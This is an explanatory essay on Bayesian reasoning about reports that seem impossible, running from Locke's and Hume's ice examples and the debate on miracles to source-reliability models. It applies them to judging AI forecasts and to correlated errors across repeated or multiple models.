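# How an AI should report outcomes its user's worldview treats as impossible

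## What it means for a worldview to rule an outcome out

People ask AI assistants for forecasts, diagnoses and the results of long calculations, and some of the answers seem impossible to them. They may then reject a true answer, or believe a false one because a capable machine produced it. What the assistant should tell them, and how much they should believe the answer, depends first on what "impossible" means. Usually it means that the answer conflicts with their worldview, the connected background beliefs they use to judge what can happen.

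Philosophers worked on this problem long before computers existed, often using ice as an example. In *Of Probability*, John Locke describes a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam about Holland. The king believed everything until the ambassador said that the water there grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the other strange stories because the ambassador seemed a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie."

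Locke held that a claim nobody can prove can be supported by its fit with the hearer's own experience and by the testimony of other people. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked across a frozen pond in a hard winter has both kinds of support, while a hearer born in the tropics has only the testimony. If the claim is contrary to all his experience, even a highly credible witness will hardly persuade him.

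In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost "reasoned justly". The prince had learned all he knew about water in a warm country. He could not have inferred freezing by analogy, because water does not thicken gradually as the weather gets colder but stays liquid down to the freezing point and then hardens at once. But Hume adds in a footnote that the people of Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not reasonably be positive about what happened to it there. Frost was therefore unlike anything in the prince's experience but did not contradict it.

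So both men had good grounds for doubt, and both were wrong about ice. The king went beyond his evidence only when he said he was sure. Hume's demand for very strong testimony is easier to defend, but the philosopher Peter Millican remarks in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’* that the prince's case suggests a rule against ever accepting testimony of a surprising new phenomenon, which would prevent science from advancing.

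### Kinds of impossibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten ordinary claims about what cannot happen, which are true for different reasons. No one can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. No one can get from London to New York in under an hour, but only because nobody has built a plane that fast. And Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows that he is innocent. Whether someone can rule Fred out depends on what they know, so a detective who has checked his alibi can do it, while a neighbour who has never heard of the alibi cannot. When people call a surprising report impossible, they are mostly speaking from the evidence they have, as the detective does, even if they believe they are stating a law.

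Some reports do contradict themselves. Locke thought that no testimony, not even a revelation, could establish such a report. His example, in the chapter on faith and reason in Project Gutenberg's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, is the claim that one body is in two distant places at once. To accept this on God's word, a person would have to be surer that the word came from God, and that he had understood it, than that a body can be in only one place at a time. Locke thought nobody could be. That seems right when the contradiction is obvious, but it is less secure when the contradiction emerges only at the end of a long proof, since Locke himself warns that the danger of a mistake grows with the number of steps.

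By contrast, the case against a report that breaks a known law of nature rests on a great deal of consistent experience, but people can misunderstand the law, as Millican observes the Indian prince did. Reasoning alone also doesn't always reveal what is strictly impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Saul Kripke's work, gold with an atomic number of 78 is arguably impossible in the strictest sense, because having 79 is part of what it is to be gold. Nobody could have known that before doing the chemistry.

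Other events break no law of nature, but nobody has seen them, such as the one-hour flight to New York. The case against an event is weakest when it is merely unfamiliar and happens regularly somewhere else. Ice forms every winter in colder countries, but to the king of Siam it seemed to contradict the nature of water, and he had no easy way to find out otherwise.

People in modern studies also sometimes confuse the improbable with the impossible. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked 149 people in the United States to label short descriptions of events as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. The researchers classed baking a cake in an oven as probable, in an air fryer as improbable, in a freezer as impossible and inside a sigh as nonsense. Participants called 7% of the improbable events impossible, and 12% of the impossible ones improbable. These rates are modest,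 and some of the disagreement may be due to the researchers' own labels. Young children confuse the two much more, and in earlier studies that Hu and colleagues review, preschoolers tended to call improbable events impossible. One explanation is that the child tries to imagine the event, fails, and concludes that it cannot happen, much as the king seems to have done when he answered the ambassador.

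### Probability and the trouble with zero

Numbers make the difference between "impossible" and "almost impossible" exact. A person's prior is the probability he or she gives a claim before hearing a report, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the report. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows how these fit together:

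new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of Joe, a man picked at random from a population in which 3% of people use heroin. Joe tests positive on a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A positive result is therefore 95% probable if he uses heroin and 10% probable if he does not, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Multiplying the odds before the test, 3 to 97, by this ratio gives 28.5 to 97, or a 22.7% probability that Joe uses heroin.

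Of 2,000 people, 60 are users, and 57 of them test positive. Another 194 positive results come from the 1,940 non-users, so only 57 of the 251 positive results belong to users.

If the prior is exactly zero, even a million honest witnesses would not raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same updating as a procedure in which a person who learns something strikes out every possibility that conflicts with it, then scales up the rest by a common factor until their probabilities add up to one. A possibility that starts at zero stays at zero when it is scaled up.

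The statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone makes false or true. Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, because someone who gave it 0 would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. Bayesians still disagree about whether rationality strictly requires this for every claim that logic doesn't settle, but the rule can be good advice even if it doesn't.

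The striking-out procedure also shows how seldom anyone is justified in giving an outcome zero probability. It removes only what conflicts with the evidence, and nothing the king had seen in Siam conflicted with ice in Holland. More warm years could make ice seem less likely but could never rule it out. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession quantifies this for the simplest case. If a person knows only that an event can happen or not, and it has failed to happen in n independent trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1 in n + 2 on the next one, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

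Hu and colleagues had 50 more participants rate the same kinds of events on a slider from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0, but this doesn't mean participants gave them a 5% chance. The slider showed no numbers, and the nonsense items, such as the cake inside a sigh, averaged 4.2. Much of the 5.0 probably reflects imprecise use of the slider rather than a belief that the events could happen.

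A better argument is that evidence could change people's minds about what they call impossible. The king of Siam would presumably believe in ice if he stood on a frozen canal in January, but under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Most verdicts of "impossible" therefore make better sense as near-zero priors, low enough that the person treats the claim as impossible in practice.

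### Why a worldview is more than one low number

The king found the ambassador's story that water turns solid in cold weather improbable because of what he believed about water, cold, and how liquids and solids behave. To accept it, he would have had to revise some of those beliefs and admit that a small change in the weather can transform a substance all at once. One good witness might have partly corrected his disbelief if it had not depended on other beliefs, but those beliefs still made the story improbable after he heard the report.

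The ambassador's report was evidence for ice only if the king assumed that the man was honest, had seen what he described, and had been translated correctly. When the report contradicted the king's beliefs about water, it followed only that at least one of those beliefs or assumptions was false. The king decided that the ambassador was lying, though he had believed all the man's earlier strange stories. He could equally have kept his beliefs about water by deciding that the ambassador had been fooled, or that "water" meant something else in Dutch.

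Absorbing a report in this way is not always a fault. Locke points out that hardly anyone can keep in mind the proofs of everything he believes. People remember that they once looked into a question and what they concluded. Someone who gave up a belief at the first argument he could not answer would have to change his mind whenever he met a more skilled arguer. Locke thought it unreasonable to expect people to give up settled opinions on a stranger's authority, especially if they suspect the stranger has an interest in the matter. He also thought that people hold most firmly to the opinions they have examined least, so the firmness of a belief is poor evidence that it is well supported.

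The same report can be strong evidence to one person and weak evidence to another without either making a mistake in arithmetic, because on the Bayesian account, whether one thing is evidence for another always depends on what else the person believes. Still, when a report conflicts with their worldview, a reasonable person blames whichever assumption was least certain beforehand, and can name some report or observation that would lead them to blame the worldview. Someone who would blame the source of every conceivable report is in practice giving the outcome a probability of zero, even if their stated prior is only near zero.

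### Dismissal, blind acceptance and calibrated uptake

Uptake is how much a report changes a person's belief. Joe's drug test gives a standard to measure it against. An employer who knows that 3% of people use heroin and trusts the test's figures should raise their estimate of the chance that Joe uses heroin from 3% to about 23%.

Suppose the employer reasons that hardly anyone uses heroin, so the test must be wrong, and raises the probability that Joe is a user only to 5%. This is dismissal, which means moving less than the report warrants. If the employer hears that the laboratory is excellent and concludes that Joe is almost certainly a user, that is blind acceptance, or moving more than the report warrants because of who or what made it. People often make this second mistake with tests that are good but imperfect. They treat a result that greatly strengthens the case for a claim as if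 it settled the claim, and forget how unlikely the claim was to begin with. Locke was harsher about believing things on other people's say-so in general. He wrote that if the opinions of those we think well of were grounds enough, men would have reason to be Catholics in Spain and Lutherans in Sweden.

When people respond to reports in a calibrated way, their confidence matches how often such reports prove true. An employer who gives each of the 251 people who tested positive a 23% chance of being a user will be right about the group, since 57 of them are users, but the employer can't tell from that figure whether Joe is one of them.

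The right response to a report can look like disbelief. If asked whether Joe uses heroin, the employer at 23% would answer "probably not", despite having raised the estimate more than sevenfold. Reports of near-impossible things often call for a large increase that still leaves the claim improbable, so a listener's final yes or no is a poor guide to whether they took the report seriously. The final estimate also depends on the starting point, and someone who had other reasons to suspect Joe and began at 50% should end at about 90% on the same test. The distinction between taking a report seriously and dismissing it fails for a person who starts at exactly zero, because Bayes' rule then warrants no change and even ignoring the report would not count as dismissal.

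### A forecast of 46°C

Suppose a town's record high is 39°C. A resident asks an AI assistant for next week's weather, and the assistant forecasts a high of 46°C. Before seeing the forecast, the resident would have put the chance of it getting that hot at 1 in 100,000.

The forecast is logically consistent and breaks no law of nature, and other towns have been that hot. Much like Hume's Sumatrans, the resident has long experience of the place but none under the conditions the assistant is predicting.

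The record alone does not give a probability as low as 1 in 100,000. If it went back a hundred years, or about 5,200 weeks, Laplace's rule would give roughly 1 in 5,200 for the next week, though this crude figure treats a week in January like one in July. The rest of the resident's doubt comes from the worldview: the breeze that always arrives by evening, the summers that older neighbours describe, and the size of a seven-degree jump over the record. The worldview also allows the resident to explain the forecast as a mistake. The assistant may have used data for another town or got a digit wrong, since 46 is one digit away from 36.

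To decide how much to revise their belief, the resident needs to know how often the assistant forecasts 46°C before a week that does reach 46°C, and how likely it is to make that forecast before an ordinary week. The second figure is the false-report probability. The resident can't work it out from the assistant's overall error rate, because a forecaster can be wrong quite often and still almost never forecast 46°C before an ordinary week.

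## Hume on miracles and the arithmetic of unlikely reports

In *Of Miracles*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume considers when a sensible person should believe a witness who reports something contrary to all experience. He starts from the rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". People can't tell by reasoning alone that a witness's words will match the facts. They trust witnesses because they have usually found them to be right, so their trust rests on experience, as their beliefs about the weather do.

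If the witness reports something unusual, the listener has to weigh their experience that most people are truthful against their experience that such things rarely happen. Hume thought that the weaker experience cancels part of the stronger, and that we should believe only as strongly as the remainder supports. He quotes a Roman saying about stories too incredible to believe even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty.

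A miracle, which Hume defines as a violation of a law of nature, is the extreme case. A dead man coming back to life would be a miracle because, Hume says, nobody in any age or country has observed it, whereas the sudden death of a seemingly healthy man is not, because people have often seen that happen. Hume calls such uniform experience a proof, so even perfect testimony for a miracle could only set one proof against another. He concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him they had seen a dead man restored to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the person was lying or mistaken, or that the event had happened, and he would reject the greater miracle.

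This is a problem for Hume's own example of the Indian prince, whose experience of liquid water was as uniform as anyone's experience of death. Hume replied that ice was extraordinary for the prince but not miraculous, because the prince had experienced water only in other circumstances. The philosopher of science John Earman argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* that this reply fails. Circumstances are never exactly the same twice, so somebody has to decide which ones matter, and the prince believed that temperature made no difference to whether water stayed liquid. If he was wrong to reason from warm weather to cold, it is hard to see why anyone may reason from the past to the future, since that too is a step from observed cases to unobserved ones.

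Hume could reply that the experience of all mankind counts, and that Russians know about ice. But the prince could learn what Russians know only from testimony, whose value was in question. Earman adds that if humans arose in the heat of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice, and by Hume's rule the whole species would have had a proof against it. He thinks the prince should have assigned a low probability to water turning solid, though it need not have been extremely low, because the prince had presumably seen steam condense and molten metal harden. If uniform experience gives only a low probability, not a proof, the extraordinary and the miraculous differ only in degree, and the question is how strong a report must be to overcome a given improbability.

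### Where the maxim gives the right answer

Millican applies the maxim to events that are merely improbable, beginning with a medical test. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and the test for it is right 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. In a population of a billion, 1,000 people have the condition, and 999 of them test positive. So do 999,999 of the people who don't have it. Therefore, about one in a thousand positive results is correct.

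Hume's maxim gives the same answer more simply. The chance of a wrong result is 0.1%, a thousand times the chance of having the condition, so a patient shouldn't believe a positive result. The maxim also gives the right threshold, because a positive result is more likely right than wrong once more than 0.1% of people have the condition. Trusting a good test and forgetting the condition's rarity is now called the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with recognising it, at least implicitly.

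### Price and the lottery

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes's death, replied to Hume in his *Four Dissertations*. He pointed out that people constantly and rightly believe reports of events that were far less probable than a mistake by the source. In a passage that Earman reprints, Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three. It prints nine stories about uncommon events, such as people being struck by lightning or women having triplets. Each event is rarer than an error in the newspaper, so a follower of Hume would reject all nine stories, although about six are true.

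In Millican's version of the lottery example, there are 1,000 tickets, and a newspaper clerk takes down the winning number by telephone. The clerk gets it right 99% of the time and otherwise writes down a random wrong number. The holder of ticket 718 reads that it has won. The chance of a mistake was 1%, and the chance of 718 winning was 0.1%, so by Hume's maxim the ticket holder shouldn't believe the newspaper. Nearly everyone would believe it, and they would be right 99% of the time.

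Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". By his reasoning, if a witness has no motive to deceive and is right nine times in ten, anything the witness reports has a nine in ten chance of being true, however improbable it was before. But the same reasoning would give every positive result on the medical test a 99.9% chance of being right, when the true figure is about 0.1%. Each man is therefore right about only one of the two cases, Hume about the test and Price about the lottery.

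### The assumption that Hume and Price shared

Millican explains this by saying that both men thought a given kind of testimony has the same strength whatever it reports. Hume needed this assumption to weigh the testimony, "considered apart and in itself", against the improbability of the event, and Price needed it to treat the witness's reliability as the probability that the event happened.

Millican shows that the assumption is false with a daily prize draw that has four possible outcomes. B is 100 times less likely than A, C is 100 times less likely than B, and D is 100 times less likely than C. A newspaper prints the correct result 97% of the time. When it makes a mistake, each of the three wrong results is equally likely, so each has a 1% chance of appearing. Over 101,010,100 draws, these assumptions give the following counts:

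| Outcome | Times it happens | Times the newspaper reports it | True reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000,000 | 97,010,101 | 97,000,000 | 99.99% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 1,970,101 | 970,000 | 49.24% |
| C | 10,000 | 1,019,701 | 9,700 | 0.95% |
| D | 100 | 1,010,197 | 97 | 0.01% |

The newspaper is equally careful every day, but its reports of A are almost certainly true and its reports of D are almost certainly false. A million of the D reports come from days when the result was A. Price would have given each of these reports a 97% chance of being true. Hume would have been right that reports of less likely outcomes are less credible, but his maxim sets the wrong threshold for believing them. Applying it to B means comparing the newspaper's 3% error rate with B's probability of about 1%. This makes an error three times as likely as the event, although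 a report of B is true almost half the time.

The maxim is off by a factor of three because a mistaken newspaper could print any of three wrong results. The newspaper's overall error rate is 3%, but the chance that it prints B when the result wasn't B is 1%. The comparison should use this false-report probability instead of the overall error rate. In the lottery, a mistaken clerk could report any of 999 wrong numbers, so the maxim is off by a factor of 999. The maxim needs no correction for the medical test, because a yes/no test has only one way to be wrong.

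The odds rule shows why, since the likelihood ratio has the false-report probability as its denominator. In the lottery, the probability that ticket 718 wins and the clerk reports it correctly is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%. The probability that some other ticket wins and the clerk reports 718 by mistake is 99.9% × 1% × 1/999, or 0.001%. A report of 718 is therefore 99 times as likely to be true as false. With a million tickets, 718 would be a thousand times less likely to win, but the clerk would also be about a thousand times less likely to report it by mistake. The two changes cancel, so a newspaper's report is good enough evidence of the winner in a lottery of any size.

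Price thought the same would happen with balls taken from a heap. A witness who is right nine times in ten says that someone has drawn a black ball in the dark. Price thought this report was equally good evidence whether the heap held 67 white balls and 33 black, or 99 white and one black. But a witness who misjudges a white ball can only call it black, so the chance that a drawn white ball is reported as black stays at 10% however rare black balls are. The report therefore has an 82% chance of being true if the heap holds 33 black balls, but only an 8% chance if it holds one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a similar case in 1814, with one white ball among 999 black ones, and Earman uses it to show that Price's principle holds for lotteries but not in general.

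Price did see that the circumstances of a report could matter. Suppose some friends bet that a particular number will be drawn first in a lottery, and a man who knows about the bet tells them he heard that number drawn. Price says the friends would hardly believe him, but they would believe a stranger who knew nothing of the bet. Each number had the same chance of being drawn, and both men may be equally honest in general, but the stranger had no reason to name that number unless he had heard it. Laplace calculated the probabilities for a related case, in which a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 has been drawn out of a thousand. If he has no favourite number, the announcement is 90% likely to be true. If he has money on 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 7.5%.

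Millican accordingly revises the maxim to say that no testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not unless the probability of a false report of that particular event, when it doesn't happen, is lower than the probability of the event itself. This follows from the odds rule, provided that the source is more likely to miss the event when it happens than the event is to happen, which is true of most rare events and most sources. Someone who applies the new maxim can't dismiss strange reports in general, as Hume hoped to, and has to find out how often people or machines make that kind of report by mistake.

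### The forecast of 46°C, worked out

The resident of the town with a record high of 39°C put the chance of 46°C next week at 1 in 100,000. Suppose the assistant forecasts 46°C before 90% of the weeks that get that hot and before 1 in 10,000 of the weeks that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000, which raises the odds from about 1:100,000 to about 9:100, a probability of about 8%.

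The 8% comes from counting forecasts over ten million imaginary weeks. A hundred of those weeks reach 46°C, and the assistant forecasts 90 of them. It also falsely forecasts 46°C in about 1,000 of the other 9,999,900 weeks. So when it forecasts 46°C, it is right about 90 times in 1,090, or 8% of the time. The resident should still expect the forecast to be wrong, although extreme heat is now more than 8,000 times as likely as it was before the forecast.

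Now suppose the resident finds a separate forecast from a service that uses its own measurements and methods. The service confirms 90% of true forecasts and only 0.9% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. It therefore confirms 81 of the 90 true forecasts and nine of the 1,000 false ones, so the probability of 46°C is now 81 in 90, or 90%. By itself, this check would have raised the probability only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. It has a much larger effect here because the assistant's forecast had already raised the probability to about 8%.

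An assistant with a lower overall error rate can still be less reliable when it forecasts an extreme. Suppose one assistant gets the week's high wrong three times in ten, but nearly always by only a degree or two, so it falsely forecasts 46°C only once in 100,000 ordinary weeks. A second assistant is wrong just once in a hundred weeks, but its errors come from misread data and one in ten of them is a forecast of 46°C, so it falsely forecasts 46°C once in 1,000 weeks. If the first assistant correctly forecasts 70% of real 46°C weeks and the second 99%, a forecast of 46°C has a 41% chance of being right when it comes from the first and a 1% chance when it comes from the second.

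The probability of a false report can also change from week to week. An assistant that sometimes gets a digit wrong is more likely to forecast 46°C by mistake when the true high will be 36°C than when it will be 12°C.

Unfortunately, it is hard to find out how rare a rare mistake is. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, if an error has not appeared in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. To support a figure of 1 in 10,000, the assistant would need some 30,000 ordinary weeks without a false forecast of 46°C, which is almost 600 years in one town. Testers could collect that many in a year from 600 towns, by counting forecasts that beat the local record by seven degrees and then fail. They would have to assume that the assistant makes the same sorts of mistakes everywhere. The figure matters a lot: at 1 in 1,000 the resident's 8% would drop below 1%, and at 1 in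 100,000 it would rise to 47%. (A resident who isn't sure which figure is right will also learn something about the assistant from the forecast itself.)

Choosing the prior also takes care. Millican criticises Hume for treating a miracle as just a very improbable event. A Christian agrees that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, but believes that God suspended that course once, so more examples of people staying dead don't help settle whether he did. Millican still thinks it reasonable to reject miracle reports, but his reason is that nobody has good evidence of any supernatural intervention. Similarly, if an unprecedented mass of hot air is approaching, the town's records are a poor guide to next week, and a resident who learns of it should start from a higher prior than 1 in 100,000.

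### Earman's case against Hume

Earman is much harsher on Hume than Millican is, and thinks the maxim is either empty or wrong. He takes the "falsehood" of the testimony to mean the probability that the event didn't happen, given the testimony. The maxim then means that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more likely than not. George Campbell, a Scottish minister, made much the same complaint in 1762. Millican replies that Hume plainly meant to offer a method for comparing two quantities a person can estimate beforehand. This seems the fairer reading, but the lottery is a counterexample to the maxim when it is read this way.

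Earman's deeper objection is to Hume's "proof" from uniform experience. In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, Earman (1993) takes this proof to mean that an event nobody has ever observed has a prior probability of zero, which no testimony could raise. Scientists don't reason that way, since they have spent much time and money looking for proton decay, which past experience suggests has never happened. The search would make no sense if they thought decay had no chance of occurring.

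Earman trusts actual miracle reports no more than Hume did. As an illustration, he gives a miracle a prior probability of 1 in 100 million and considers a witness who is already a believer and would almost certainly report the miracle if it happened. For the report to make the miracle more likely than not, the chance of the witness reporting it when it hadn't happened would have to be below about 1 in 100 million, and believers can fool themselves or be tempted to fool others. But this is a judgement about particular witnesses, and someone who knew them to be unusually careful could judge differently. Earman thinks that only detailed investigation of the cases can settle the question, and that Hume was wrong to present his own cynicism as a principle of reasoning.

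### Many witnesses

Hume also underestimated what numbers can do. Suppose each witness has a chance p of reporting an event if it happened and a chance q of reporting it if it didn't. If n independent witnesses all report it, Earman's result comes to this:

new odds = old odds × (p/q)ⁿ

As long as p is greater than q and the prior isn't zero, enough witnesses will bring the probability arbitrarily close to certainty. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, used this argument against Hume in 1838. With p at 90% and q at 10%, six witnesses raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 84%.

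Even unreliable witnesses can make the same event more likely than not if enough of them agree. If each reports the event 90% of the time when it happens and 60% of the time when it doesn't, 29 witnesses are enough. All 29 must agree, because one denial cancels more than three reports that the event happened. A witness is four times as likely to deny the event if it didn't happen. Someone who hears only from the witnesses who said yes can't use the formula.

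Agreement between witnesses is especially strong evidence when they could have given many different answers. Laplace imagined two witnesses to the drawing of one number out of a hundred, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If both say that number 2 came up, the odds that they are right are 2,079 to 1, because two people who lie separately would rarely pick the same wrong number. With only two numbers, the odds would be 21 to 1. Laplace added the condition that the witnesses have no secret agreement.

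The result depends on the witnesses being independent, which means that if the event didn't happen, one witness's false report doesn't make another's more likely. Independent witnesses may still agree when the event did happen, because they are both responding to it. Earman discusses the great many people in the United States who say that aliens abducted them, and who describe similar captors and medical examinations. He says that even hundreds of millions of such witnesses wouldn't convince him, though a piece of a flying saucer might. The witnesses have seen the same television programmes, so they would tell similar stories whether or not aliens had visited. Even if they were kept apart, an investigator would still have to rule out the possibility that human brains are built to produce this kind of experience.

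### Why asking the AI again adds little

Repeated answers from one AI model have the same problem. The resident might ask the assistant about next week's weather in 20 separate conversations and get 46°C every time. The conversations can't influence each other, but they share a model and its training data, and probably look up the same weather information.

If the resident wrongly treated two of these answers as independent, each would have a likelihood ratio of 9,000, and the probability of 46°C would jump from 8% to 99.9%. Suppose instead that the assistant reliably repeats its correct forecasts, but that half of its false ones are random slips, which disappear when someone asks again, and half come from a fault that produces the same wrong answer every time. Requiring twenty matching answers then removes about 500 of the 1,000 false forecasts. That leaves 90 true forecasts out of 590,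 a probability of 15%, which further repetition wouldn't raise.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly catches slips, but it helps less when more of the model's mistakes are systematic. Rewording the question may expose a few more mistakes, but not a false belief that affects the model's answer to every version.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. They may have learned the same errors from overlapping training text, and similar training methods may have given them similar habits of reasoning. They may also consult the same source when they answer. Suppose half of the assistant's 1,000 false forecasts came from a broken weather feed that the resident's second service also uses. The service would confirm all 500 of those forecasts, plus four or five of the rest. Its agreement would then raise the probability of 46°C to only about 14%, compared with 90%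 for an independent check.

Asking what would make two models wrong in the same way is therefore more useful than counting how many models agree. A weaker forecaster with its own instruments can be more informative than several excellent models that share their data. But when models with a common source disagree, the user learns that at least one has made a mistake the source doesn't explain.

### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

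People often sum up Hume's argument in the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Peter Annet, an English critic of Christianity, expressed the same idea before Hume's essay appeared, writing that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Earman considers it a platitude. Hume's religious opponents accepted it as readily as he did, but they thought they had the extraordinary evidence.

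The slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is correct if an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. A claim with a prior of 1 in 100,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to become as likely as not. The forecast of 46°C had a ratio of 9,000, which was too low to do this.

But evidence like this can look ordinary. The careless clerk's note that ticket 718 won has a likelihood ratio of almost 99,000, because the clerk would so rarely have written that number by mistake. In a lottery with ten million tickets, a line in the same newspaper would have a ratio of nearly a billion. Someone who refused to believe it without sworn statements from the organisers would be misapplying the slogan.

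Evidence can look extraordinary and still be weak. An AI might support a surprising conclusion with 30 pages of fluent argument and hundreds of references. If it would produce such a document for 90% of true conclusions and 60% of false ones, the document's likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so its length and polish should barely change how likely the reader thinks the conclusion is.

The slogan is about what people should believe, but they often have to act before they believe. At 8%, the resident should still think the town probably won't reach 46°C, but an 8% chance is a good reason to check on an elderly neighbour and test the fan.

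## How an unbelievable report changes trust in its source

When the king of Siam called the Dutch ambassador a liar, he judged the man by how unlikely his story about ice sounded. The calculations for the 46°C forecast left out this kind of judgement because they assumed the assistant's rate of false forecasts was known. Users rarely know that rate, and a strange forecast is evidence about it.

Suppose the resident thinks the assistant is 90% likely to be careful and 10% likely to be careless. A careful assistant falsely forecasts 46°C in one ordinary week out of 10,000, and a careless one does so in one out of 1,000. Both correctly forecast 90% of real 46°C weeks. A careless assistant would make this forecast about nine times as often as a careful one, so hearing it lowers the resident's confidence that the assistant is careful from 90% to 49%. The resident's estimate of the chance of 46°C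 rises only to 4.5%, compared with 8% if they had been sure the assistant was careful.

If the week turns out cool, the resident's trust falls only a little further, to 47%. The assistant therefore loses almost as much trust by making the forecast as it would by making it and being wrong. If the town reaches 46°C, trust returns to 90%.

### A source that is either reliable or random

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, gives a simple model of this problem. It was designed for scientific instruments but works for any source. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, an unreliable one answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which kind they have.

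The model needs three numbers. The prior of the claim is h, the chance that the source is reliable is r, and the chance that a random source would make this particular report is a. If the claim is true, the probability of the report is r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable source would certainly make it and a random one might. If the claim is false, only a random source could make the report, so its probability is (1 − r)a, which is the false-report probability. Bayes' rule then gives both answers:

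new probability of the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (rh + (1 − r)a)

new probability that the source is reliable = rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

A user is searching for a lost ship on a map divided into squares. The user thinks one square has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the wreck, and that the assistant is 90% likely to be reliable. An unreliable assistant would answer at random, saying yes half the time. The user asks whether the ship is in that square, and the assistant says yes. The user's trust in the assistant falls from 90% to about 0.02%. The claim becomes 19 times more probable, but still has only about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being true.

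Now suppose the user asks where the ship is, and the assistant names the same square. A random source would pick that square one time in a million, so trust in the assistant and the probability that the ship is there both rise to about 99%. The claim and its prior are the same as before, but a random source is much less likely to name that square than to answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

In this model, trust rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller, whatever the value of r. A specific report therefore raises trust only if the claim is more probable than the random guess. If the assistant names a square in the middle of the Sahara that the user gives a one-in-a-billion chance, trust falls below 1%. Real mistakes aren't spread evenly over the map. An unreliable assistant might favour squares near famous wrecks, and if it would name this one by mistake one time in 1,000,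 trust would fall to 8%.

The drop from 90% to 0.02% is so steep because a reliable source in this model never makes a mistake. The assistant can be reliable only if the ship is in the square, so the user can't trust the assistant more than they believe the claim. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) defends the model as a minimal one for a listener who knows little about how a source goes wrong. Someone who knows that good assistants occasionally make mistakes should lower their trust less, as the resident did.

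### A source that can count against a claim

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, also philosophers, allow for a worse kind of source. In their model, which Olsson (2020) describes in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, a source's reliability is its chance of giving the true answer to a yes-or-no question. A source at 100% is always right, one at 50% is no better than a coin, and one at 0% is always wrong. The listener spreads their belief over all these possibilities, and the average, t, is their trust in the source. When the source says yes, the claim's probability changes like this:

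new probability of the claim = th / (th + (1 − t)(1 − h))

If t is below 50%, hearing yes makes the claim less probable. A buyer might reason this way about a used-car dealer who says one car is better than another. The listener also updates their trust, giving more weight to the levels of reliability at which the report was more likely. This raises their trust if they expected the claim and lowers it if they didn't.

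A near-impossible claim usually lowers trust less in this model than in the Bovens–Hartmann model, because even a good source can make a mistake. The size of the drop depends on how much experience supports the listener's trust. With the kind of distribution that Merdes and colleagues chose for their simulations, one near-impossible claim lowers a user's trust from 90% to 82% if that trust rests on the equivalent of ten past reports, but only to 89% if it rests on the equivalent of a hundred. But the model has only two messages, yes and no, so it can't represent the advantage of naming the right square among a million.

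### How reasonable people move apart

Suppose Ann and Ben both start with 67% trust in an assistant, based on little experience. It tells them two things that Ann considers almost certain and Ben considers almost impossible. Ann's trust rises to 80%, while Ben's falls to 40%. The assistant then makes a third claim, on an unrelated subject, that both consider 20% likely. Ann's estimate rises to 50%, and Ben's falls to 14%. Although they heard the same reports and followed the same rule, they reached different estimates because their worldviews differed on the first two claims.

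This could help explain why people's opinions on unrelated subjects are correlated. *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, describes a mathematical model by Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi. In the model, judging information by its source quickly splits a population into two camps that disagree about almost everything.

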